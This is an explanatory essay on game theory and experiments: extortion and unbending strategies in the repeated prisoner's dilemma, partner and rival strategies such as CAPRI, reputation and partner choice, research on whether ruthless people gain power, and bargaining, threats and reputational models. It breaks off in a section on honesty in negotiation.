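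Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the difference from the earlier experiment. It takes time to learn what works best against a program that acts partly at random, and people may care less about fairness when they deal with a machine. There may also be a strategic reason, since students who knew they were playing a fixed program had nothing to gain by holding out, whereas refusing can persuade a person to offer better terms. This would also explain why 500 rounds made no difference to students who did not know. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* reanalysed data from an experiment in which participants unknowingly played such programs. Its results likewise cast doubt on the idea that purely selfish learning explains how people adapt.

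People gave in more readily when refusing was riskier. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016), 630 students played a game modelled on climate negotiations. Each player started with €40 and could pay part of it into a common fund over ten rounds. If the group paid in less than an average of €20 per player, everyone had a 90% chance of losing whatever they had kept. Each of the 45 groups played three games. In 15 of the groups, teams of three sent a representative to play for them and could replace them after each of the first two games.

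The representatives whom voters kept after the first game had contributed less than those they replaced. Players who were selfish, judging by their own election pledges, gave 71% of their votes to selfish candidates, but fair players gave 79% of theirs to fair ones. In 73 of the 135 games (54%), fair players fully made up for what selfish players had held back. The share of groups that reached the target rose from 40% in the first game to 67% in the third, and the additional money came from fair players.

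Milinski and colleagues suggest that the fair players gave in because refusing put everything they had left at risk. Suppose that near the end the group is €6 short, and three fair players have €20 left each. If each pays another €2, they all keep €18. If they refuse, each has a 10% chance of keeping €20, worth €2 on average. In the prisoner's dilemma, refusing costs the partner only a few cents a round. However, the evidence that the selfish players were extorters is weaker than in the experiments with programs. It rests on what they contributed, and people who simply hoped others would pay might have contributed much the same amounts.

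When people play the prisoner's dilemma against each other, extortion pays only under certain conditions. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, players who behaved like extorters earned less from the game than generous ones, and came out ahead only through a €10 bonus. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one player in each pair had a stronger position. Of the 29 stronger players, 13 extorted. They averaged 27.1 cents and their partners 16.1, whereas both players averaged 22.1 when the stronger one did not extort. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people try to extort, but succeed only in games where extortion can be part of an equilibrium. In other games, their attempts made cooperation break down.

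### Refusing to give in

If giving in rewards an extorter for demanding more, a partner can try to reverse that incentive. *Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) describes "unbending" strategies, which make a fair split the extorter's highest-paying option. According to *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023), these strategies include zero-determinant strategies whose baseline payoff is above the payoff for mutual defection and no higher than the payoff for mutual cooperation.

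The stronger generous program from the 2014 experiment is one of these. It always cooperates after the other side cooperates. It cooperates with probability 2/11 if it cooperated and the other side defected, and with probability 4/11 if both defected. The table compares how an extorter does against this program and against a partner who gives in completely.

| Extorter's x | Extorter, if you give in | You, if you give in | Extorter, if you are unbending | You, if you are unbending |
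|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fair) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1.5 | 3.31 | 2.54 | 2.71 | 2.14 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.25 | 2.60 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 | 2.43 | 1.29 |

The extorter earns more by raising x if you give in, but by lowering x if you are unbending. Against an unbending player, it does best at x = 1, where both of you get 3. You can be unbending without knowing x or recognising that you are dealing with an extorter. The students in the 2014 experiment behaved somewhat like unbending players without instruction. They cooperated 81% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22% of the time after it had defected.

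Unbending strategies differ in how well they protect against other kinds of ruthless actor. *Steering control* also classifies win-stay lose-shift as unbending, and an extorter with x = 3 averages only 2.36 against it. But win-stay lose-shift gives a constant defector no reason to change, whereas the generous program does, because a constant defector averages only 2.23 against it. With the generous program, though, you get just 0.69 until the defector changes. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) found that unbending players also limit the number of extorters in a group, however large x is.

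Until the extorter changes, you earn less by being unbending than by giving in. At x = 3 you get 1.50 a round instead of 1.91, a loss of 0.41, while the extorter loses 1.23. Never cooperating would lose you 0.91 a round. If the extorter then becomes fair, you gain 1.09 a round compared with giving in, so three rounds of fair play make up for eight rounds of being unbending. The delay matters more when the relationship may end. At d = 0.9, being unbending is worthwhile only if the extorter becomes fair within about 12 rounds.

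Some extorters will never become fair. A fixed program cannot change its strategy, and an actor that cares only about its lead has no reason to, because at x = 3 it still scores one point a round more than a partner who refuses to give in. If you are sure you face such an opponent and want the highest payoff for yourself, you do better to give in, or to leave if you have an alternative worth more than 1.91 a round.

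## Can a cooperator be generous without being exploited?

Generosity is safe if the other side can never earn more by exploiting it than by cooperating. In *Partners or rivals?*, Hilbe and colleagues identified the memory-one strategies that meet this standard and called them partner strategies. A partner strategy never defects first, and it keeps the other side's average payoff below 3 unless both sides get 3. The other side can still finish ahead, as a constant defector does against generous tit for tat with a low g, but it would have earned more by cooperating. A rival strategy ensures that its user never averages less than the other side, though both may earn very little.

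### Partners and rivals

Let pCC be the chance that you cooperate after a round in which both sides cooperated, pCD the chance after you cooperated and the other side defected, pDC the chance after you alone defected, and pDD the chance after both defected. The chance that you cooperate in the first round is p0. Your strategy is a partner strategy if p0 and pCC are both 1 and

d(T − R)pDD + (1 − d)(T − R) < d(R − P)(1 − pCD),

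d(T − R)pDC + (1 − d)(T − R) < d(R − S)(1 − pCD).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, these simplify to pCD + pDD < 2 − 1/d and 3pCD + 2pDC < 5 − 2/d. You must retaliate often enough to outweigh what a defector gains, and the more readily you return to cooperation afterwards, the more often you must retaliate. The first inequality keeps a constant defector's average payoff below 3. The second does the same for an opponent who defects in the first round and after every round of mutual cooperation, but otherwise cooperates. Hilbe and colleagues proved that a strategy that never defects first and satisfies both inequalities is safe against every opponent, however much that opponent remembers.

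A rival strategy must defect in the first round (p0 = 0), keep defecting after mutual defection (pDD = 0), and satisfy d(pCD + pDC) ≤ 1. The first two conditions mean that its user never cooperates first. The third means that the more readily you cooperate after the other side defects on you, the less readily you can cooperate after defecting on them.

| Strategy | Partner? | Rival? |
|---|---|---|
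| Tit for tat | If d is above 2/3 | Only if the game never ends |
| GRIM | If d is above 1/2 | Only if the game never ends |
| Generous tit for tat | If g is below 1 − 2/(3d) | No |
| Win-stay lose-shift | No | No |
| Extortion, opening with a defection | No | Yes |
| Always defect | No | Yes |
| Always cooperate, tit for two tats | No | No |

The stronger generous program from the 2014 experiment with German students is also a partner strategy when d is above about 0.81. If d is 1/2 or less, no memory-one strategy can be a partner, not even GRIM.

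No strategy can be both a partner and a rival in a relationship that may end, because a partner has to open with cooperation and a rival has to open with defection. Tit for tat is both in an endless game, because the 5 points it can lose to a defector don't affect its long-run average score. This also requires that nobody makes mistakes, since a single mistake sets off the echo of retaliation.

### When each does better

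Rivals do best in small groups and short relationships. Suppose everyone in a group plays everyone else, and one member always defects while the rest play tit for tat. At d = 0.9, the defector gets 14 points per opponent. In a group of two, the other player gets 9. In a group of three, each tit-for-tat player gets 9 from the defector and 30 from the other cooperator, an average of 19.5, which is more than the defector's 14. At d = 0.6, the group needs at least eight members for the cooperators to outscore the defector.

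*Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak, 2018) reports the same pattern in simulated populations whose members imitate successful players. Each simulation tested ten million randomly drawn strategies. Partners prevailed when cooperation was valuable, the population was large, relationships were long and mistakes were rare. Small populations favoured rivals, as they favour extorters, because a player there can get ahead by lowering a few others' scores. The paper also cites an experiment in which people cooperated less when they paid attention to how much others were earning.

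So a partner strategy suits someone who deals with many people over a long time. Someone who faces a single opponent, and loses whatever that opponent gains, has more reason to act as a rival. But two rivals who follow the rules above never cooperate.

### Strategies that are both

A player with a longer memory can recover from mistakes without falling behind. Yi, Baek and Choi (2016), in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, looked for strategies with three properties. Two players using such a strategy should cooperate almost all the time when mistakes are rare, no opponent should be able to outscore a user repeatedly, and a user should earn more than an unconditional cooperator. The last property prevents the drift towards unconditional cooperation.

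No strategy based only on the previous round has all three properties, because a player who sees only that round cannot tell whether their own defection was a mistake or a justified punishment. Among the 65,536 deterministic strategies based on the previous two rounds, Yi and colleagues found four that have all three, which differ only in how they respond to simultaneous mistakes. They recommend the one they call TFT-ATFT. Its user normally plays tit for tat, but after defecting by mistake does the opposite of the other side's last move. The user returns to tit for tat once both sides cooperate again, or if the other side keeps defecting while the user cooperates.

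Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, used a supercomputer to search the roughly 18 quintillion strategies that remember three rounds. About 7 trillion act as both partner and rival. Murase and Baek singled out CAPRI, because five rules describe it:

1. Cooperate if both sides cooperated in the last three rounds.
2. Accept punishment if you defected by mistake, and keep cooperating.
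3. Punish the other side with one defection if it breaks mutual cooperation, and then cooperate again if it accepts this.
4. Recover cooperation if one side cooperates after a spell of mutual defection.
5. In all other cases, defect.

Suppose Rowena and Colin have been cooperating for some time, and Colin uses CAPRI. Rowena defects by accident in round 1. In round 6 she defects on purpose, and this time she refuses to accept the punishment.

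| Round | Rowena | Colin | Payoffs | Colin's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects by accident | cooperates | 5, 0 | Cooperate |
| 2 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 | Punish |
| 3 to 5 | cooperates | cooperates | 3, 3 | Punish (cooperating again) |
| 6 | defects on purpose | cooperates | 5, 0 | Cooperate |
| 7 | defects again | defects | 1, 1 | Punish |
| 8 | defects | defects | 1, 1 | Defect otherwise |
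| 9 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 | Defect otherwise |
| 10 | cooperates | cooperates | 3, 3 | Recover |

The accident costs each of them one point, since they get 5 over two rounds instead of 6. Colin doesn't have to work out whether Rowena meant to defect in round 6. If she had accepted the punishment in round 7, her deliberate defection would also have cost her one point. By refusing, she gets 7 points in rounds 6 to 9 instead of the 12 she would have got by cooperating. Colin also gets 7, so she gains no lead. Checking every possible reply to these rules shows that, as long as Colin makes no mistakes, nobody who starts from mutual cooperation can ever get more than 5 points ahead of him.

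CAPRI is harsher than this example suggests. If Rowena starts cooperating in round 8 and never stops, Colin defects forever and she gets 0 in every round, because his fourth rule applies only after he has defected three times in a row and she has defected twice and then cooperated. She is unlikely to guess that she can still restore cooperation by defecting twice more and then cooperating, so it makes sense for Colin to tell her his rules. Murase and Baek point out that this is safe, because knowing the rules doesn't help anyone outscore him.

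TFT-ATFT recovers from accidents more slowly than CAPRI. If both players use it and Rowena defects by accident, both defect in the next round. She then cooperates while Colin defects, and after that both cooperate. But a TFT-ATFT user who has not made a mistake returns the other player's cooperation in the following round, as tit for tat would.

| | TFT-ATFT | CAPRI |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds remembered | 2 | 3 |
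| Cost of an accidental defection to each of two users | 3 points | 1 point |
| Average for each user in the conflict after a misread move | 2.5 | 1 |
| How a persistent defector regains cooperation | By cooperating once | By cooperating at the right time |

Both strategies rely on the strong assumptions that the game never ends, mistakes are rare, and each side sees correctly what the other did. The exact payoffs don't matter, as long as mutual cooperation beats both mutual defection and taking turns defecting, and defecting on a cooperator beats being defected on.

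The most fragile assumption is that both players see each other's moves correctly. Suppose both use CAPRI and Colin mistakes one of Rowena's cooperative moves for a defection. He punishes her. She sees an unprovoked defection and punishes him, and from the fourth round after the misreading both defect every time. They stop only after one of them cooperates by accident. If one move in a hundred goes wrong, that takes about 50 rounds, and each of them loses about 100 points. Under TFT-ATFT, the same misreading starts the alternating retaliation seen in tit for tat, and each loses an average of half a point a round. So CAPRI suits relationships in which people sometimes defect by accident but can easily establish what happened. If they often disagree about the facts, a little random forgiveness is safer.

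Murase and Baek tested CAPRI in simulated populations where most of the other strategies responded only to the opponent's last move. It dominated under nearly all the conditions they tried, including small populations, where rivals had done best before. They left the question of how easily people can use it to future experiments. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* (2020) extends CAPRI to larger groups. In groups of three or four, a player using it eventually treats most randomly chosen memory-one players much as a constant defector would. CAPRI is therefore generous mainly to players who follow similar rules.

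### Leaving

All these strategies assume you have to stay with the same partner. If you can leave, you can limit your loss to one betrayal without changing the other side's behaviour. That makes leaving useful against people who care only about getting more than you, or who will never offer fair terms.

Leaving deters a cheat only if new victims are hard to find. A cheat who finds a new cooperator every round gets 5 each time. If each search takes one round in which the cheat earns nothing, the cheat averages 2.5 per round, less than the 3 available from honest cooperation.

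You also need a good enough chance of finding a better partner. Suppose you value each round at 90% of the one before, and your partner always defects. If you stay and defect too, you get a payoff of 1 each round. If you leave, you spend one round without a partner, then meet someone who will either reciprocate from then on or always defect. Leaving is worthwhile if more than about 10% of potential partners reciprocate. If finding a new partner takes five rounds, the threshold rises to about 38%. A partner who knows you have few alternatives can therefore treat you worse without losing you.

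Giving only one player the option to leave can even encourage exploitation. In the earlier experiment on asymmetric power, one player could replace a co-player with someone who was sitting out, once every ten rounds. The replaced player then earned nothing for a while. According to Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak, the players with this option learned to make others cooperate while cooperating much less themselves.

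### Choosing partners and passing on reputation

Choosing partners carefully at the start matters most when the first betrayal could do great damage. Take the earlier example in which the chance of reciprocation had to be at least 86%, and suppose 75% of candidates would reciprocate. A background check that catches 80% of the cheats and wrongly rejects 10% of the honest candidates raises that share to 93% among those who pass. If the cheats obtain false references and the check catches only 40% of them, the share is 82%, below the required 86%.

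Reputation can deter a cheat who never meets the same person twice. Suppose again that the cheat values each round at 90% of the one before, and that if a betrayal becomes known, everyone defects against the cheat from then on. A betrayal gains 2 points now and risks losing 2 points in every later round, so the cheat is no better off betraying if the chance of it becoming known is at least about 11%. But if only the next partner hears about it, the cheat loses at most 1.8 points in present value, and so gains by betraying even when that partner is certain to hear.

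False accusations weaken this deterrent because they give honest people less to protect. If an honest player has a 5% chance in each round of being permanently branded a cheat, the chance of exposing a real betrayal has to be at least 21% to deter betrayal. With a 20% chance of false accusation, it has to be at least 51%. A ruthless actor can exploit this by accusing people who might speak out, which discredits them and makes everyone trust reports less. Reports that others can check against records are much harder to undermine this way.

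Reports of bad behavior at work often don't reach the people who need them. Medical Xpress (2018) says that employees with abusive leaders tend to find another job rather than report the abuse. Leaving protects them, but the next employee may arrive without warning. *Massive psychology study reveals disturbing truths about Machiavellian leaders* (Dolan, 2025) describes a similar problem, found in an analysis of 163 samples by Marbut, Harms and Credé. Machiavellian leaders, who tend to expect the worst of others and use deceit to get their way, had much worse relationships with their subordinates, yet their bosses and coworkers were no less likely to see them as effective. Marbut recommends interviewing subordinates, but only if their anonymity is guaranteed.

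### Do ruthless people gain power?

The best long-term study found that ruthless people were neither rare nor unusually common in powerful positions. We would expect them to be rare there if reputation worked well inside organisations, and unusually common if ruthlessness paid. In *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative) do not have an advantage*, Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020) measured the personalities of students at American universities, then assessed their power at work about 14 years later. Measuring personality first matters because having power can make people more disagreeable.

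The first study followed 457 people and measured their power by their own reports of their influence, control over subordinates and rank. People who had been one standard deviation more extraverted as students had about 0.25 standard deviations more power. The same difference in disagreeableness was associated with only 0.045 standard deviations more power, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.14, so the study found no clear effect. The second study followed another 214 people and also collected ratings from 540 of their coworkers. Its estimate for disagreeableness was 0.02, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.15. Neither study found that disagreeable people did better in combative workplaces, or that a moderate amount of disagreeableness was best.

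The coworkers' ratings suggest why. Disagreeable people were more intimidating, which was associated with having more power, but they were also less generous and helpful, which was associated with having less. Anderson and colleagues estimate these two effects at about +0.11 and −0.16, so they roughly cancel out. Building alliances and being good at the job were more closely linked to power than intimidation was, but disagreeable people were not clearly better or worse at either. These are correlations, so they do not prove that generosity or intimidation caused anyone's rise.

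The study provides little evidence about people at the very top. Its participants were about 38 years old on average, and samples of a few hundred people contain very few who run large organisations. A link too weak to detect in such samples could still matter at that level. Suppose the true correlation is 0.14, the upper end of the first study's interval, and that disagreeableness and power both follow a bell curve. The most powerful person in every thousand would then typically be almost half a standard deviation more disagreeable than average. Anderson also told Medical Xpress (2020) that the findings do not directly apply to electoral politics, although he expects disagreeable politicians to have trouble keeping allies.

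*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Crede, 2019) combined 92 samples and found a weak positive link between psychopathic traits, such as callousness and lack of empathy, and becoming a leader. According to Medical Brief, the link appeared in men but was largely absent in women, and the researchers concluded that concern about psychopathic leaders may be exaggerated. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms nevertheless warn that organisations are failing to screen out men with these traits.

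Research on chief executives covers people closer to the top of companies. *Are CEOs Different?* (Kaplan and Sorensen, 2021) uses 2,603 assessments of candidates for senior management jobs. Candidates with greater general ability and better interpersonal skills were more likely to be hired. *Have CEOs Changed?* (Decressin, Kaplan and Sorensen, 2024) covers more than 4,900 assessments. Candidates for chief executive had weaker interpersonal skills after the financial crisis than before it, but those whom companies hired did not. However, a skilled manipulator might score well on interpersonal skills without acting in good faith. None of these studies shows whether ruthlessness helps people keep power once they have it, and Anderson and colleagues also leave that question open.

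## How should one answer an unfair offer or a threat?

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side can only cooperate or defect. In most real deals, the two sides must also settle who gets how much. If an owner values a used car at $5,000 and the only buyer in town values it at $8,000, a sale creates a gain of $3,000, and the price determines how they split it. A ruthless partner may be willing to make such a deal but still demand almost all of the gain.

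### The ultimatum game

Economists study this problem with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. If the sum is 10, a 6:4 split gives the proposer 6 and the responder 4.

A responder who cares only about this one payment should accept any offer, since even 1 is better than nothing. But a proposer who knows this will offer 1 and keep 9. The responder could instead refuse everything below 5 and make sure proposers know it, so that their best offer is 5:5. But people can sincerely disagree about what is fair. Suppose Colin found the customer for a job he and Rowena did together, and he believes this entitles him to 6. Rowena thinks they should split the money evenly. If she refuses 6:4 on principle, they lose the whole 10 over a difference of 1.

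### Accepting some of the time

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed a policy between these two, which *Probabilistic Negotiation* restates for a sum of 10, where the fair share is 5. If the proposer offers 4 and keeps 6, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the proposer gets slightly less than 5 on average. If the proposer tries to keep any amount x above 5, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/x.

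| Split | Responder accepts just under | Proposer expects just under | Responder expects about | Responder's loss compared with 5:5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5:5 | always | 5 | 5.00 | 0 |
| 6:4 | 5/6 (83%) | 5 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| 7:3 | 5/7 (71%) | 5 | 2.14 | 2.86 |
| 8:2 | 5/8 (63%) | 5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 9:1 | 5/9 (56%) | 5 | 0.56 | 4.44 |

If the proposer asks for x out of 10, the responder should accept with a probability below 5/x, and the margin should grow as x rises, so that greedier proposers earn less on average. For example, if the responder accepts a 6:4 split 82% of the time and a 7:3 split 69% of the time, the proposer averages 4.92 from offering the first and 4.83 from offering the second.

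Refusing hurts the responder too. At 8:2, a responder who follows the policy gets 0.75 less on average than one who accepts. But a proposer who understands the policy has no reason to offer less than 5, so the responder should rarely have to refuse. If Colin sincerely believes 6:4 is fair, he and Rowena still make a deal about five times in six.

The policy also gives responders a reason not to exaggerate what they deserve. A responder who claims that 8 is their fair share could accept a 5:5 split only 2/5 of the time, so they would expect to get 2 from an offer worth 5.

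*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes an earlier version of the idea, in which both sides settle for a smaller deal. In it, two programs play a prisoner's dilemma for four rounds. They can read each other's code, so they can enforce an agreement. If both defect, each scores 2 a round here instead of 1.

| Outcome | You | Other side |
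|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate, which you consider fair | 12 | 12 |
| You always cooperate, the other side defects once | 9 | 14 |
| What the other side considers fair | 11 | 13 |
| A compromise you can accept | 10 | 11 |
| Both always defect | 8 | 8 |

You should refuse an offer that gives you 9 and the other side 14, because otherwise everyone who reads your code will offer you only that. You should also refuse 11 for you and 13 for them, even if they sincerely believe it is fair, since accepting would reward people for adopting convenient ideas of fairness. But you can safely accept 10 for you and 11 for them. They get less than the 12 they would have had by agreeing to what you consider fair, so they have gained nothing by holding out, and you both do better than the 8 you would each get from mutual defection.

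Stuart Armstrong replied with a less wasteful rule: each side gets what the other considers its fair share. You would get 11 and the other side 12, which is better for both than 10 and 11. The weakness, raised in a further reply, is that the other side's payoff depends only on your idea of fairness, so it can lower its estimate of your fair share without reducing its own payoff. An actor who cares about being ahead of you would do that. Under Yudkowsky's rule, pushing your share down also lowers the other side's payoff.

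### When the policy fails

The proposer has to know the policy and believe it. Once the proposer has offered a 6:4 split, the responder can get 4 by accepting and nothing by refusing, so the proposer may well suspect that the responder will give in. A long relationship makes refusal more credible. Suppose that one firm refusal would persuade the proposer to offer 5 in every later round, while accepting would keep the offers where they are. Refusing an offer of y is then worthwhile if the continuation probability d is at least y/5. This threshold is 0.4 for an offer of 2 but 0.8 for an offer of 4, so refusing a slightly unfair offer is worthwhile only in long relationships.

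A proposer can also try to commit first. In a reply to *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a commenter imagines a proposer who fixed an offer of 2 before hearing about the responder's randomized policy, so the policy can no longer change the offer. The case for following the policy anyway is that making exceptions for early commitments would teach people to commit early. This argument is good only if future proposers will hear what happened.

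The policy also works only if a refusal leaves the proposer with nothing. If the proposer can take the same 8:2 offer to a second responder who uses the same policy, the two attempts yield nearly 6.9 on average, more than the 5 from a fair offer. Yudkowsky therefore adds that you have to take the other side's alternatives into account. Responders also have to refuse more often if some of them accept anything. If a fifth do, and proposers cannot tell who they are, the rest have to accept 8:2 no more than about 53% of the time to keep it from being more profitable than a fair offer.

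When two sides have very different ideas of fairness, they lose most of the possible gain. If each sincerely believes it deserves 8 of the 10 points, the responder accepts an 8:2 split only a quarter of the time, so three quarters of the gain is lost on average. Yudkowsky assumes that each side has a fair split in mind but doesn't derive one. The payoffs alone can't determine it, because there is no common unit for comparing what a point is worth to two people.

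Finally, *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes a rare case of someone rolling a die over a deal. Before a performance review, an employee who ran the risk analytics team at a financial technology company told the boss that the chance of staying would be 100% after a top rating, 90% after an average one, and 70% after a below-average one. The rating was average, and the employee rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed. The boss never saw the roll. One commenter warned that such a scheme would destroy trust in most other workplaces.

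In repeated dealings, Rowena can get the same effect more simply by accepting Colin's 8:2 terms on five projects out of every eight and declining the other three. He then averages 5 a project, she averages 1.25, and he can check that she is doing what she said. The unbending strategies described earlier use a similar principle against extortion over many rounds.

### How people respond to low offers

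People refuse low offers more often than Yudkowsky's policy requires. Across 75 sets of experimental results, proposers offered 40% of the sum on average and responders refused 16% of offers. In one set of results, with $10 to split, responders accepted 96% of 5:5 offers, 79% of 6:4, 45% of 7:3 and 27% of 8:2. At those rates, a proposer would earn an average of $4.80 from an even split, $4.74 from 6:4 and only $2.16 from 8:2. Each responder may simply have had a lowest acceptable offer, but a proposer who doesn't know it still risks refusal.

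Responders consider the proposer's intentions as well as the amount offered. They accept an offer of $2 far more often if they know that the rules prevented the proposer from offering more. But strategy doesn't fully explain refusals, because about 30 to 40% of responders still refuse unfair offers in versions of the game where refusing leaves the proposer's share untouched. Refusing also doesn't show that someone would make a good partner. *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game* found no correlation between people's tendency to refuse and how cooperative they were in other games, including the prisoner's dilemma.

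### Threats

A responder who refuses an 8:2 split leaves the proposer no worse off than if the two had never met. A blackmailer threatens to leave the victim worse off than that unless the victim gives in. Yudkowsky's rule for bargaining forbids ever giving in to blackmail. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) quotes his explanation that an agent benefits from being able to respond to offers of trade but not from being able to respond to threats. People who know they can't gain by threatening an agent have no reason to threaten it.

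The arithmetic of sometimes giving in supports him in most cases. Suppose Colin demands 10 from Rowena and threatens to publish a letter that would cost her 50 and cost him 1 in legal trouble. If she pays with probability p, he expects 10p − (1 − p), compared with 0 if he leaves her alone. The threat is unprofitable only if p is below 1/11. In general, p has to stay below c/(x + c), where x is the demand and c is what carrying out the threat costs the threatener. If publishing would cost Colin 40, Rowena could pay almost 80% of the time without making the threat worthwhile. But she has to know his costs, and he gains if she overestimates them, so without good information she does better to refuse every time.

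Refusing deters only people who can foresee it. A mugger with a knife doesn't know how you respond to threats, so it is sensible to hand over your wallet. Refusing also doesn't deter a rival who benefits from hurting you, because such a person loses nothing by carrying out the threat.

It can also be hard to tell whether something is a threat. If an employer says it will stop paying a bonus it has paid for ten years, whether that is a threat depends on whether one compares the employee's position with last year's or with having no job there. Two people who both refuse to give in to threats can therefore still end up in a fight, each believing the other started it.

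*The Commitment Races problem* describes how agents who look only at consequences may race to commit first, because they threaten anyone who might give in and give in to credible threats themselves. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni gives an example with two AI systems that can bind their successors. Each locks in a demand for 60% of some resource before it can check what the other has done, and conflict follows.

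The agenda proposes ways to make failed bargaining less harmful without changing who concedes what. One is to give a bargaining agent a surrogate goal. For example, its owner could design it to care about protecting a pile of worthless tokens slightly more than it cares about the owner's real interests. Anyone who wants to threaten the agent then does best to threaten the tokens. The agent concedes as much as it would have before, so the threatener loses nothing, but if they carry out the threat, they destroy only the tokens. Another method is for both sides to agree in advance to accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

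Neither method requires the two sides to agree on what is fair. But each side may fear that the other will demand more once conflict is less harmful, and they may insist on different versions of the arrangement. According to DiGiovanni, the existing proof that agents would choose such arrangements also assumes that each agent can verify how the other would have behaved in other circumstances.

### An opponent who may be immovable

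Some people refuse to compromise, and this gives everyone else a reason to imitate them. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) analyses two bargainers who each have a small chance of being immovable, meaning that they demand a fixed share and never accept less. An ordinary bargainer can give in at any time, but will first pretend to be immovable in the hope that the other gives in.

Suppose Rowena and Colin are dividing 10 and each demands 6. A deal loses 10% of its value to each of them for every month of delay, and each has a 1% chance of being immovable, meaning that they will never give in. Rowena can have 4 now by giving in. If she waits a month she loses about 0.4, but if Colin gives in she gains 2. She is therefore willing to wait only if he gives in at a rate of at least 0.4/2, or 20% a month. In equilibrium each gives in at that rate, at unpredictable times. The longer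 Colin holds out, the more likely Rowena thinks he is to be immovable. Her estimate rises from 1% to 10% after about a year, and by 23 months anyone who isn't immovable has given in.

| Each demands | Each gives in at a monthly rate of | Average wait for a deal | Each ordinary bargainer expects | Lost through delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 2.5 months | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | 7.5% | 6.7 months | 3 | 4 |
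| 8 | 3.3% | 15 months | 2 | 6 |

If each bargainer has a 1% chance of being immovable, then in 98% of pairs both are ordinary and could have split the money evenly on the first day. The chance that both are immovable and never agree is only 1 in 10,000. Ordinary bargainers would expect the same payoffs if the chance of being immovable were 0.1%, so even a slight suspicion that the other side is immovable is enough to cause the same damage.

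Greed does not pay in this model, even for someone with no scruples about pretending. Fanning and Wolitzky (2020), in *Reputational Bargaining*, a survey of the field, explain that a smaller demand puts a bargainer in a stronger position. If Rowena demands 8, she leaves Colin only 2, so waiting costs him little and he will wait even if she rarely gives in. Her holding out is then weak evidence that she is immovable, while his reputation grows twice as fast. To make up the difference, she has to give in at the very start with a probability of 90%. Here is how she does against Colin's demand of 6, if each of them still has a 1% chance of being immovable:

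| Rowena demands | Who may give in at the start | Rowena expects | Colin expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Rowena (90%) | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| 6 | Neither | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | Colin (60%) | 4.6 | 5.0 |

Patience helps as well. Abreu and Gul proved that if both sides can choose from a wide range of demands, and the chance of being immovable shrinks towards zero at a similar rate for both, delay disappears and the shares depend only on how much each side loses by waiting. If the deal loses 5% of its value to Rowena each month and 10% of its value to Colin, she gets two thirds. A ruthless bargainer who can wait will therefore do well against someone who needs a quick deal, even without making threats.

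These results assume that both sides understand the equilibrium and expect each other to follow it. *Reputational Bargaining With Minimal Knowledge of Rationality* (Wolitzky, 2012) calculates the share a bargainer can guarantee if the other side is rational but may hold any beliefs about the bargainer's strategy. A bargainer with a 1 in 10 chance of becoming committed to an announced position can guarantee 30% of the total, and one with a 1 in 1,000 chance can still guarantee 13%. The bargainer does this by initially demanding that share and then asking for compensation for every delay.

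The outcome also depends on where the stubbornness comes from. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a variant by Kambe in which both sides start out flexible and may become stubborn only after stating their demands. In this variant, they choose compatible demands and agree immediately.

In laboratory tests, people imitate opponents who never change their demands. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2014) had people bargain with a partner who might be a computer with a fixed demand. According to Fanning and Wolitzky, participants made the same demand as the computer more often than a control group did, but many still asked for an equal split, and deals took longer than the theory predicts. Outside the laboratory, one side rarely gives in completely. In *Bargaining with Incomplete Information or Reputation*, Wolitzky (2024) notes that studies of union contracts and eBay sales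 find more compromise than models of this kind allow, including many offers to split the difference.

A good alternative to a deal can remove the other side's reason for pretending to be immovable. If Colin demands 6 and Rowena could get 4.5 elsewhere, convincing her that he won't move only makes her leave. Fanning and Wolitzky report that Compte and Jehiel added such alternatives for both sides to the model, with a single aggressive demand available to each. The bargainers then stopped pretending and agreed at once. In an experiment by Heggedal and colleagues, alternatives made people less likely to copy aggressive computer demands. But the participants walked away too often, so they wasted as much of the possible gain as they did without alternatives.

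## What does honesty cost in a negotiation, and how can it be protected?

To refuse unfair offers, you need to know roughly what a fair one would be, and that depends on facts the other side may keep private. Suppose Rowena would sell a machine for anything above 60, and Colin would pay up to 100 for it. A sale creates a total gain of 40. If Rowena tells Colin her limit and he keeps his private, he can offer 61, which gains her 1 and him 39. She can't tell that the offer is unfair, because for all she knows the machine is worth 62 to him. If only Colin reveals his limit, she can ask for 99. If both reveal their limits, 80 is the natural price, and each gains 20.

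### Three kinds of honesty

People use "honesty" to mean not lying, disclosing everything relevant, and keeping promises. Rowena loses only because she discloses and Colin does not. She could have declined to discuss her costs without lying. By keeping a promise to deliver, she gives up only what she could have gained by cheating, and repeated dealings or reputation can make up for that.

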